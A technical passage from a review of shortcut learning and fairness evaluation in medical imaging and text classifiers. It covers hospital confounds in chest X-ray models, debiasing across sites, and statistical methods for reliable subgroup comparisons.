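The model scored 0.815 at a new hospital, slightly higher than its score within either of its training hospitals. The unusual figure is its 0.931 on the pooled test set, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't by itself show a failure at the new hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test set.

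The pair calculation from Gowda and colleagues' X-rays also explains the 0.931. In about 73% of the pooled pairs, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without from NIH. Both come from Mount Sinai in 18% of pairs and both from NIH in 7%. Suppose a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and otherwise does as well as the pooled model does within each hospital. Its score would be

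0.73 + 0.18 · 0.805 + 0.07 · 0.733 = 0.93,

which matches the measured score.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right helped, but they weren't necessary. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

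Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the same two hospitals | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
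| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A stronger link raised the score inside the pool and lowered it at Indiana. The lower score at Indiana suggests that the link also made the networks worse at recognising pneumonia, since all the Indiana images come from one place. But this evidence is weak, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals at Indiana overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and from 0.552 to 0.730 for the cohort in the first row.

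In that first cohort, 99% of the pneumonia patients come from Mount Sinai, but the correlation between hospital and diagnosis is only 0.22 because just 5% of all patients have pneumonia. When a label is rare, a shortcut can be very useful even if its correlation with the label is small.

The problem can also occur within a single hospital. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, 41.1% of those from the wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department, and a network told the two departments apart without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

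Models newer than these networks also lose performance at new sites. An October 2025 review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports losses of up to 24% in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model classifies correctly. Sensitivity (the true positive rate) stayed above 85% in most of the external tests.

### Gaps that shrink when patients are matched

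When the attribute is a patient characteristic such as race, researchers usually look for gaps in error rates between groups. Earlier work had found that chest X-ray models wrongly classified sick Black patients as healthy more often than sick white patients. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of this gap came from the test data.

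Networks were trained on two collections of X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston. Each test set was then resampled so that racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and disease rates. The table gives false positive rates. For "no finding", a false positive is a patient with disease whom the model classifies as healthy. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

| Label | Data | White patients, original → resampled | Black patients, original → resampled |
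|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| No finding | MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 25% → 21% |
| Pleural effusion | CheXpert | 21% → 21% | 16% → 18% |
| Pleural effusion | MIMIC-CXR | 22% → 22% | 15% → 16% |

The gap for "no finding" disappeared on CheXpert and shrank from six points to one on MIMIC-CXR. Most of the gap for effusion remained. The true positive rate for effusion also stayed lower for Black patients, at 72% against 78% on the resampled CheXpert data and 80% against 85% on MIMIC-CXR.

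Resampling changed these false positive rates because it changed which patients were in each group. Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than white and Asian patients, and the network's representations placed younger patients near those with no finding. If the network more often mistakes young sick patients for healthy ones, Black patients will have a higher error rate until resampling matches the groups by age. The decision threshold also depends on the mix of patients, because Glocker and colleagues set one threshold to give a false positive rate of 20% over all patients.

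A gap on the original test set can therefore come from age and not from any use of race, but it is still harmful. Among Stanford's actual patients, the network missed disease in 23% of sick Black patients and 20% of sick white patients. The original data measure how often the network misses disease in each group, and the resampled data help to explain why.

Glocker and colleagues conclude that the networks really are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients after resampling. On MIMIC-CXR the figures are 0.90 and 0.89, so the network ranks Black patients at least as well as white patients, and the gap in detection comes from applying one threshold to everyone. Resampling can't correct wrong labels. If doctors systematically misdiagnose one population, every model's measured error rates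 will be wrong for that population.

They also tested each network on the other hospital's images. The gaps hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the test data caused the gaps. But "no finding" was more common among Black patients than white patients at both hospitals, so both networks could have learned the same link between race and that label.

### Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

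In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested debiasing across sites. Four of the five authors also wrote *Change is Hard*. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels, four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds, and tested them on five other collections, two from Bethesda and one each from Stanford, Alicante and Hanoi. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two populations in the rate of missed disease.

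Debiasing worked on the Boston data. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), ordinary networks had a gap of about 20 points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar.

On the other collections, overall performance carried over well, but fairness often didn't. For each of the 16 pairs of label and attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the other collections. For effusion and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50. Five pairs had negative correlations, and three more had positive ones below 0.5.

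An identity helps to describe such changes:

new gap = old gap + (change in population 1's rate − change in population 2's rate).

One network trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" had almost the same false positive rate for women and men there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of 3.2 points. These increases show that the network's performance worsened more for women, but not why.

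Yang and colleagues also compared eight rules for choosing a network using only Boston data. They considered only networks whose AUROC was close to the best baseline's, and measured how much larger the chosen network's gap was at the new site than the smallest gap available there. Across 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute, the best rule was to choose the network whose representation contained the least information about the attribute. This worked better than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial removal, which directly reduces information about the attribute, gave the smallest average gaps of the six methods.

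This appears to conflict with the poor results for adversarial removal in the text experiments of Tan and colleagues and the medical images of Jones and colleagues. But those studies measured performance, and a network can have a small gap between groups without being more accurate for any of them. The findings about the rule and the method may also be a single finding, since adversarial removal produces networks whose representations reveal little about the attribute being removed.

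The result has other limits. The published P values are as low as 10⁻⁹³, but they compare 1,000 bootstrap estimates per rule, and more bootstrap draws would make them even smaller. Only one of the five outside collections, CheXpert, records race, so only 8 of the 42 combinations involve race. A representation that reveals race also doesn't prove that the network uses race. Glocker and colleagues could predict race about as well from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs as from those of a disease network. Even without a causal interpretation, the selection rule is useful for predicting fairness elsewhere.

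For "no finding", the networks with smaller gaps also had larger differences between populations in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Chouldechova's formula predicts this kind of conflict when prevalences differ.

Alternatively, each hospital can debias its model separately. In *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022) adjust a trained network by briefly retraining it or by removing the units that contribute most to the gap. To do this, a hospital needs its own images with recorded attributes, but it doesn't have to train a model from scratch.

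### Imposing a link on real scans

Differences between hospitals do not show which properties a network can exploit. SpurBreast, a breast MRI dataset by Won et al., tests this directly with real scans from one university hospital. Every patient has cancer, and the label records whether a single slice of the scan contains a tumour. In one version, all tumour slices in the training and validation data come from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all tumour-free slices come from 3-tesla scanners. The test patients are a random sample without this link. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

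| Property linked to the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% / 76% | 77% / 81% |
| Type of surgery | 70% / 75% | 74% / 77% |
| Menopause | 85% / 71% | 71% / 69% |
| Ethnicity | 85% / 81% | 72% / 71% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% / 99% | 52% / 55% |

All of these links were complete, but the networks relied on them to very different degrees. They based their predictions almost entirely on field strength instead of the tumour, although people can't see the difference between the two kinds of scan. Ten repetitions with other patients gave the same result. Ethnicity reduced performance far less, and part of that reduction may come from the smaller training set of 200 patients.

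This fits Bell and colleagues' point that a link is harmless if the model can't detect the attribute. A scanner setting changes the whole image, while ethnicity may leave few traces in a single slice. SpurBreast doesn't show how often such links occur in practice, because Won et al. created them by selecting patients. They also didn't test a debiased network or a reversed link.

### Debiased models on new patients

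Recent clinical studies have seldom tested debiased models on patients from other institutions. A September 2026 review, *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, warns that success on an internal test set doesn't show that the improvement will persist elsewhere.

*Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection* (February 2026) studied a blood test that looks for cancer in chemical marks on DNA fragments. It tested a debiasing method on new samples from sources that had not supplied the training data. Before debiasing, healthy African Americans received lower cancer scores than other healthy people, and the paper reports that its method removed this bias.

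The new group included 68 African Americans, only three of whom (4.4%) had cancer. The AUROC for African Americans before debiasing was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 1.00. The results therefore provide some information about the scores of healthy people but almost none about whether debiasing helps to find cancer in African Americans. The same laboratory also processed all the new samples with the same protocol, which removed one of the main differences between real sites.

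### Several changes at once

Resampling can't reproduce every shift that occurs in real data. A new hospital may use a scanner that is missing from the training data, or have patients whose disease is at a different stage. Its images may also contain a shortcut that nobody has recorded, such as Mount Sinai's inverted colours.

With hospital data, a drop in performance has many possible causes. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana X-rays showed outpatients. The labels differed too. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, so the 34.2% rate partly reflects that labelling rule. Yang and colleagues found that balancing their test set by age, race and disease rate reduced some gaps but left significant ones, and concluded that other shifts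 contribute.

Fixing one cause of a model's poor performance at a new hospital may leave other causes in place. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (September 2026) studied bowel images from two hospitals. It first corrected errors in how the second hospital's images had been linked to their annotations, but the first hospital's models still did worse on those images. Training new models on the second hospital's images improved overall performance, but recognition improved for only three of the five classes and declined for the other two.

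Controlled changes to the training data can narrow down the cause. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, do this with tissue slides from many cancer centres:

1. They train a network without any slides from one centre and measure its errors on that centre's slides.
2. They train another network with that centre's slides of every cancer type except one.
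3. They calculate how much the error rate changed for the missing type, and subtract the average change for the types they included.

If the network ignores the centre, training on that centre's other slides shouldn't make the missing type harder to recognise. If it uses the centre, it will tend to assign the missing type to one of the included types. For example, if errors on the missing type rise from 20% to 50% and errors on the included types fall from 20% to 10%, the measure is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. Part of this may not reflect reliance on the centre, since the network could have improved on the included types by learning how tumours look with that centre's stains. Kheiri and colleagues report substantial reliance on the centre.

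Auditing a finished model with images from a new hospital can also mislead. If a hospital's marker correlates with pneumonia in the new images, it will also correlate with the model's predictions, even if the model ignores the marker. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, using artificial images in which the correlation between one feature and the label reversed between training and audit. An audit based only on correlations got the direction of the feature's effect right 18% of the time, compared with 92% for their method, which uses the model's internal calculations.

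### Do links reverse in practice?

Published disease rates for Boston and Stanford show how much correlations differ between two real sites. Most figures in the table come from *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), the preprint of the 2024 fairness study. The fracture rates come from *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). Each entry is the ratio α, the rate in the first population divided by the rate in the second.

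| Label | Populations compared | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | ages 18–40 / over 80 | 2.75 | 5.54 |
| Pneumothorax | ages 18–40 / over 80 | 1.20 | 2.50 |
| Pleural effusion | white / Black | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Cardiomegaly | Black / white | 1.14 | 1.70 |
| Pleural effusion | men / women | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| Cardiomegaly | women / men | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Fracture | ages 60–80 / 18–40 | 1.72 | 0.85 |

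The first four links keep their direction but change in strength, some by a factor of about two. The two links with sex change direction, but they are so weak that this hardly matters. The fracture link is the clearest reversal, but it is only partial, since a complete one would have given a ratio of 0.58 at Stanford. The overall rates also differ, with "No finding" applying to 40% of the Boston images and 10% of the Stanford ones, so P(y) doesn't stay fixed as it does in a careful subsample.

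None of these studies observed a strong link fully reverse from one real hospital to another. Gowda and colleagues had to select patients from Boston and Stanford X-rays to create a reversal, and Tan and colleagues' tests move α from 4 to 1/4, a far larger shift than any in the table. When the attribute is the hospital itself, a new hospital can't reverse the link, because that hospital isn't in the training data. But two hospitals and a few broad categories are a small sample. Links with equipment could reverse more easily than links with age, for example if another hospital used Mount Sinai's emergency scanners on its wards.

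## Making subgroup comparisons trustworthy

Several of the hospital results depended on small samples, such as the 39 Indiana X-rays with pneumonia. The group that matters most is often the smallest, so subgroup comparisons need careful error estimates. They also need test data suited to the question.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate on each of four groups. With 100 test examples per group, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Some groups will score above 85% by chance and others below, and worst-group accuracy always picks the lowest. For K equally accurate groups of n examples, its expected value is roughly

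A − c_K · √(A(1 − A)/n),

where A is the true accuracy and c_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. This constant is 0.56 for two groups, 1.03 for four and about 2.3 for 56, the number of groups in the full set of biographies. With four groups, the expected worst-group accuracy is about 81% for 100 examples per group and about 78% for 25. With 56 groups of 100, it is about 77%.

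Two splits can therefore give the same classifier different scores just because their groups differ in size. The official test set of biographies has enough male nurses for an uncorrelated split with 434 examples per group. This classifier's expected worst-group accuracy is about 83% on that split, but about 81% on the anti-correlated split, where two of the groups have only 48 examples.

The bias in measured worst-group accuracy nearly disappears when the model does far worse on one group than on the others, because that group will have the lowest measured accuracy in almost any sample. The bias is largest when the model is equally accurate on all groups, which is what debiasing tries to achieve. When groups are small, worst-group accuracy therefore tends to understate the benefit of a method that works.

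One remedy is to choose the group before looking at the test results. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, report worst-group accuracy together with minority-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples. The training data determine which group that is, so the choice doesn't depend on chance variation in the test results. But the smallest group doesn't always have the lowest accuracy. Researchers can also find the worst group on the validation data and report its accuracy on the test data.

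### Measured gaps are too large

The same noise makes differences between groups look larger than they are. For four groups that all have a true accuracy of 85%, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy is about 7 points with 100 examples per group and 15 points with 25. The GAP score for the biographies is inflated too. If the underlying true positive rate were 85% for both women and men in every occupation, and each rate were measured on 100 people, GAP would still be about 5 points.

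Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the range, the ratio of highest to lowest and the variance. All six overestimated the true differences in simulations. For the variance, they derive the size of the error:

E[measured variance] = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_k²,

where σ_k is the standard error of group k's score. Subtracting the average squared standard error removes the bias.

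Confidence intervals need a further correction. The usual bootstrap resamples the test examples with replacement and recalculates the score each time. The original test set already contains sampling noise, and each resample adds about as much again, so subtracting the noise once leaves the bootstrap values too high. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both amounts. They simulated 100 groups of about 50 people each and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

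| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change a conclusion. Using census data on 48,842 people, Lum and colleagues trained a classifier to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero, so the test set is too small to tell whether the classifier treats the groups equally.

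### Estimates for small groups

The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly in small groups. If a classifier gets all 25 examples in a group right, the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, which covers the true accuracies that could plausibly have produced the result, runs from 87% to 100%. For 20 correct answers out of 25, it runs from 61% to 91%. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing subgroups, uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and similar scores.

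According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), bootstrap intervals match the textbook ones in larger groups but share their faults in small ones, where many resamples contain no example of some outcome. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals when any count is in single digits. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares pairs of clinical models within subgroups. In its simulations, the large-sample formulas for detection rates became reasonably accurate at about 200 examples per group.

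Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 56 groups and a 5% threshold, a researcher should expect about three significant results even if no group differs from the rest. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all remaining patients and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The correction makes real differences in small groups harder to detect, so naming a few important comparisons in advance is better.

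Pooled estimates borrow information from other groups. A simple version is

estimate = w · (group's own accuracy) + (1 − w) · (average over groups), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies between groups and σ is the standard error for this group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) finds that three methods of this general kind all give substantially more accurate estimates than the raw group scores. But *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) shows that a heavily pooled regression fails when the groups' accuracies are far apart, and *SureMap* (2024) finds that complete pooling is best only when data are extremely scarce.

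Spurious correlations create large differences of this kind. The hypothetical baseline, for example, has 95% accuracy on the agreeing groups and 60% on the conflicting ones. With 25 examples in a conflicting group, w is about 0.76, and pooling moves the group's estimated accuracy from 60% to 64%, which hides part of the failure. Pooling the two conflicting groups with each other is safer than pooling them with the agreeing groups, but it still assumes that the two are similar.

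When two classifiers are tested on the same examples, a paired test makes the comparison more precise without requiring more data. Suppose they classify 82 and 78 of 100 male nurses correctly. If they had been tested on separate samples, the four-point difference would have a standard error of 5.6 points. But suppose both classify the same 75 men correctly, only the first is right on another 7, and only the second is right on another 3. Only those ten men distinguish the classifiers, and the standard error falls to 3.1 points. The difference could still easily be due to chance.

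### Test-set error and training seeds

All these intervals describe one trained classifier. A debiasing method is a procedure that produces a different classifier with each random seed, which determines things like the order of the training data. If s_seed is the standard deviation between runs and s_test the error from the choice of test examples, the average of R runs has a variance of roughly

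s_seed²/R + s_test².

Adding runs reduces only the error from random seeds, and reducing the error from the limited number of test examples requires more examples. If the standard deviation across seeds (s_seed) is 3 points and the standard error from test sampling (s_test) is 3.6 points, going from one run to five reduces the total standard error from 4.7 to 3.8 points.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured both sources of error in speech recognition. They fine-tuned the same model with six seeds and compared error rates across ethnic groups. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the error rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds, while a 95% bootstrap interval for one run was only 1.76 points wide. The range of six values covers about 2.5 standard deviations and a 95% interval covers almost four, so the standard deviation between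 seeds was about four times the one from the choice of test recordings. In another data set, used to compare accents, enlarging the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower but left the spread between seeds almost unchanged.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) seems to have found the opposite. Across 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Nearly all of this was noise from the test set's limited size. On unlimited new images of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.03 points.

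The two results are consistent once we account for the test distribution. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimated true spread between them was 0.034 points on ordinary test images but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The speech models differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings like their training data but by 8.57 points on a different collection. Runs that score about the same on a correlated split can therefore differ considerably on an anti-correlated one, as Tan and colleagues also found with text classifiers.

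No fixed number of seeds is enough for every study. When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled and diversified the training data, the spread between seeds on most measures no longer exceeded the effect of the design choice they were studying. They estimate that detecting the same difference in the ratio of highest to lowest error rate would take five seeds for ethnicity and 94 for accent, but stress that these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. It is sensible to start with five seeds, publish the result of every run, and add more seeds if the spread is as large as the claimed improvement.

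### Which test data answer which question

Researchers disagree about the best test set partly because they want to know different things.

| Question | Score | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can the classifier recognise the label when the attribute is no help? | Average accuracy with equal groups | The recorded groups capture the link |
| How badly does it serve any one group? | Worst-group accuracy | The list includes every group that matters |
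| How many errors will users see? | Average accuracy with the expected deployment mix | The mix is known and stable |
| What happens if the link changes? | Shift curve | Only the group shares change |

Orgad and Belinkov found precision gaps that changed sign with the mix of groups, and results like theirs are the argument for balanced test sets. They also advise keeping either the score or the data set fixed while varying the other, so that readers can tell which one caused a change. The main objection to balanced test sets is that real applicants don't arrive in equal groups. A balanced average can also hide over-correction.

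Worst-group accuracy is useful because large groups dominate an average. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns simulated research participants, recommends reporting it beside the average for this reason. But besides the sampling bias, worst-group accuracy ignores every group except one. A method that raises the worst group from 70% to 71% and lowers the other three from 95% to 72% counts as an improvement.

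A test set with the mix expected in deployment is the right choice for predicting total errors, but a classifier can score higher on it by using the attribute. Score differences between groups are also harder to interpret on such data, because the groups may differ in other ways. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) addresses this by comparing each subgroup's score with the score for the whole population after reweighting that population to resemble the subgroup.

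The shift curve fits the proposal in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* to test several strengths and kinds of shift. Teney and colleagues also want benchmarks to report several scores instead of one, so there may be no overall winner. Testing extra strengths can add less information than it seems to, because the group accuracies already determine average accuracy on every subsample of one pool. The extra splits are informative when the score ranks all examples together, as AUROC does, when the method adapts to the test data, or when the correlation involves a different attribute.

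These positions conflict only if a paper must report a single number.

### A protocol

1. **Fix the selection rule before testing.** State which validation data and score will choose the settings, how many settings each method may try, and which comparison is the main one. Give the baseline the same number of tries. Otherwise a method can win through extra tuning or a convenient choice of score.
2. **Score the same trained model on every split.** Retraining can hide a loss, as it did with VQA v2. Repeat the whole procedure with several seeds.
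3. **Publish the count and accuracy of every group.** Anyone can then calculate average accuracy for any mix, with its standard error. With two labels, the same figures also give true positive rates, false positive rates and precision. With more labels, precision requires a table of predicted against true labels for each attribute value. Releasing the individual predictions and scores also allows paired tests and AUROC.
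4. **Plot the shift curve with its uncertainty.** The curve shows where two methods change places, and the error bands show how precisely the data locate that point.
5. **Include a baseline trained on rebalanced data.** Simple balancing has often matched or beaten more complicated methods, so a new method should have to beat it.
6. **Include a deliberately over-corrected model.** At a training agreement rate of 0.95, weights of 0.053 for agreeing examples and 19 for conflicting ones reverse the link. If this model wins, the score rewards over-correction, as it did in VQA-CP.
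7. **Check that the ordinary baseline fails.** Otherwise debiasing has nothing to repair.
8. **Check the attribute labels by hand, especially in the conflicting groups.** Errors here can hide a failure. In the earlier example with 5% of genders recorded wrongly, a third of the recorded "men nurses" were women. If the classifier's true accuracy is 96% on women nurses and 70% on men nurses, the recorded group would score 79%. For attributes known only as probabilities, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives a plausible range for the resulting error in measured disparities.

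Small groups should stay in the published table even when their intervals are very wide. *meval* lets users set a minimum group size, which keeps an analysis manageable, but Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalise the people in them.

### What the three example classifiers would support

Suppose we test the hypothetical baseline, debiased and over-corrected classifiers on the uncorrelated split with 434 biographies per group, and the two groups of each kind have equal accuracy. The table shows which claims the results would support. The standard errors do not use pairing, which would probably reduce them.

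| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The debiased classifier is more accurate than the baseline. | Only for a stated mix | The lines cross at ρ = 0.76, with a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.84. |
| Debiasing helps the worst group. | Yes | Accuracy rises from 60% to 82%, with a standard error of 3 points. |
| The debiased classifier ignores gender. | No | It is still 6 points less accurate on the conflicting groups. |
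| Over-correction improves accuracy on balanced data. | No | The gain is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.3. |
| The over-corrected classifier is the most robust. | No | It wins only when ρ is below about 0.30. |

The remaining 6-point gap might equally come from biographies that are harder to classify for other reasons. Even a gap of zero would not prove the third claim, because the effects of using gender and of a difference in difficulty could cancel out.

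The results can also help an employer choose between the two classifiers. Suppose the employer expects 1,000 applicants with an agreement rate of 0.88. The baseline would misclassify about 92 and the debiased classifier about 127. Switching to the debiased classifier would prevent 26 errors among the 120 applicants in conflicting groups and cause 62 more among the other 880. The switch reduces total harm only if an error in a conflicting group counts at least 2.3 times as much as one in an agreeing group. More testing can make these numbers more precise, but the employer still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

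### Changing the attribute within one input

Even a balanced split compares different people, whose examples may differ in difficulty. Counterfactual pairs avoid this by changing the attribute within a single input. For example, a researcher could replace "he" with "she" throughout a nurse's biography and check whether the predicted occupation changes. Each pair contains both attribute values with the same label, so the attribute and label are uncorrelated, and only the edit can make one version harder than the other.

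Orgad and Belinkov describe one such data set, Winobias, which tests whether a program can work out who a pronoun refers to. Its sentences come in pairs, one following a stereotype about occupations and the other contradicting it. Orgad and Belinkov also suggest adding a counterpart of the other gender for every biography in Bias in Bios.

Pairs of texts that differ only in a feature such as pronouns can help explain a gap between subgroups. Suppose a classifier recognises 96% of women nurses and 70% of men nurses, and changing the pronouns in the men's biographies raises their figure to 85%. The pronouns then account for 15 of the 26 points. The other 11 could come from other signs of gender or from biographies that are harder to classify.

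This example also shows the main limit of the method, which is that it is hard to change one attribute without leaving traces of it or changing something else. A biography may mention a women's college or a first name, and changing only the pronouns leaves those clues in place. Changing everything associated with gender might remove facts about the person's career. Edited text can also look unnatural, so that the classifier responds to contradictions in the text instead of the gender. Some attributes, such as the hospital that took an X-ray, affect the whole image in ways nobody can fully list.

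Editing images can also supply a group that doesn't exist in the data. Le and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions in which 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, while none of the 2,513 malignant cases did. They digitally added patches to some malignant images, outside the lesion. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary training and 75.1% with their method, which removes about half of a trained network's connections. Without real malignant cases with patches, nobody can check whether the artificial ones are as difficult to classify as real ones.

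Low sensitivity to edits isn't enough by itself, since a classifier that always answers "nurse" has it too. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on both versions of each input. They should also report how many predictions change in each direction, because this reveals over-correction.

### Testing damage to correlated attributes

Removing one attribute from a representation can damage information about others, and the damage depends on how strongly the attributes are linked. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) therefore reports the damage separately for strongly and weakly linked attributes. Its method trains a classifier to detect the unwanted attribute and repeatedly adjusts each representation to make detection harder. It allows changes only in directions that also vary among similar natural examples.

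In one experiment, they removed the 40 attributes recorded for the CelebA portraits one at a time, and measured how well new classifiers could then predict the five attributes most correlated with the removed one and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated attribute is wearing lipstick, with a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value. The table shows the number of removed attributes, out of 40, for which the average loss of accuracy stayed within a limit, both for the strongest version of MANCE and for Obliviator, an earlier method.

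| Attributes checked for damage | Loss allowed | MANCE | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five least correlated | 1 point | 39 | 15 |
| Five least correlated | 3 points | 40 | 29 |
| Five most correlated | 1 point | 19 | 2 |
| Five most correlated | 3 points | 34 | 15 |

If Avitan and colleagues had tested only weakly correlated attributes, MANCE would have appeared almost harmless. They also point out that readers need to know how many cases fall within the limit to interpret how much of the unwanted attribute remains. Each method's average covers only those cases, so a method that succeeds only on easy attributes can have an excellent average.

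Avitan and colleagues chose each method's stopping point on the same test images they used for the final results, which probably makes the figures too favourable. Each test set also has only 300 images, so a one-point loss means three images per attribute.

The losses for correlated attributes are also hard to interpret, because the test images keep the natural correlations. A classifier for lipstick may lose accuracy only because it can no longer use gender as evidence. An uncorrelated split would help separate this loss from real damage, but the dataset may contain very few men wearing lipstick.
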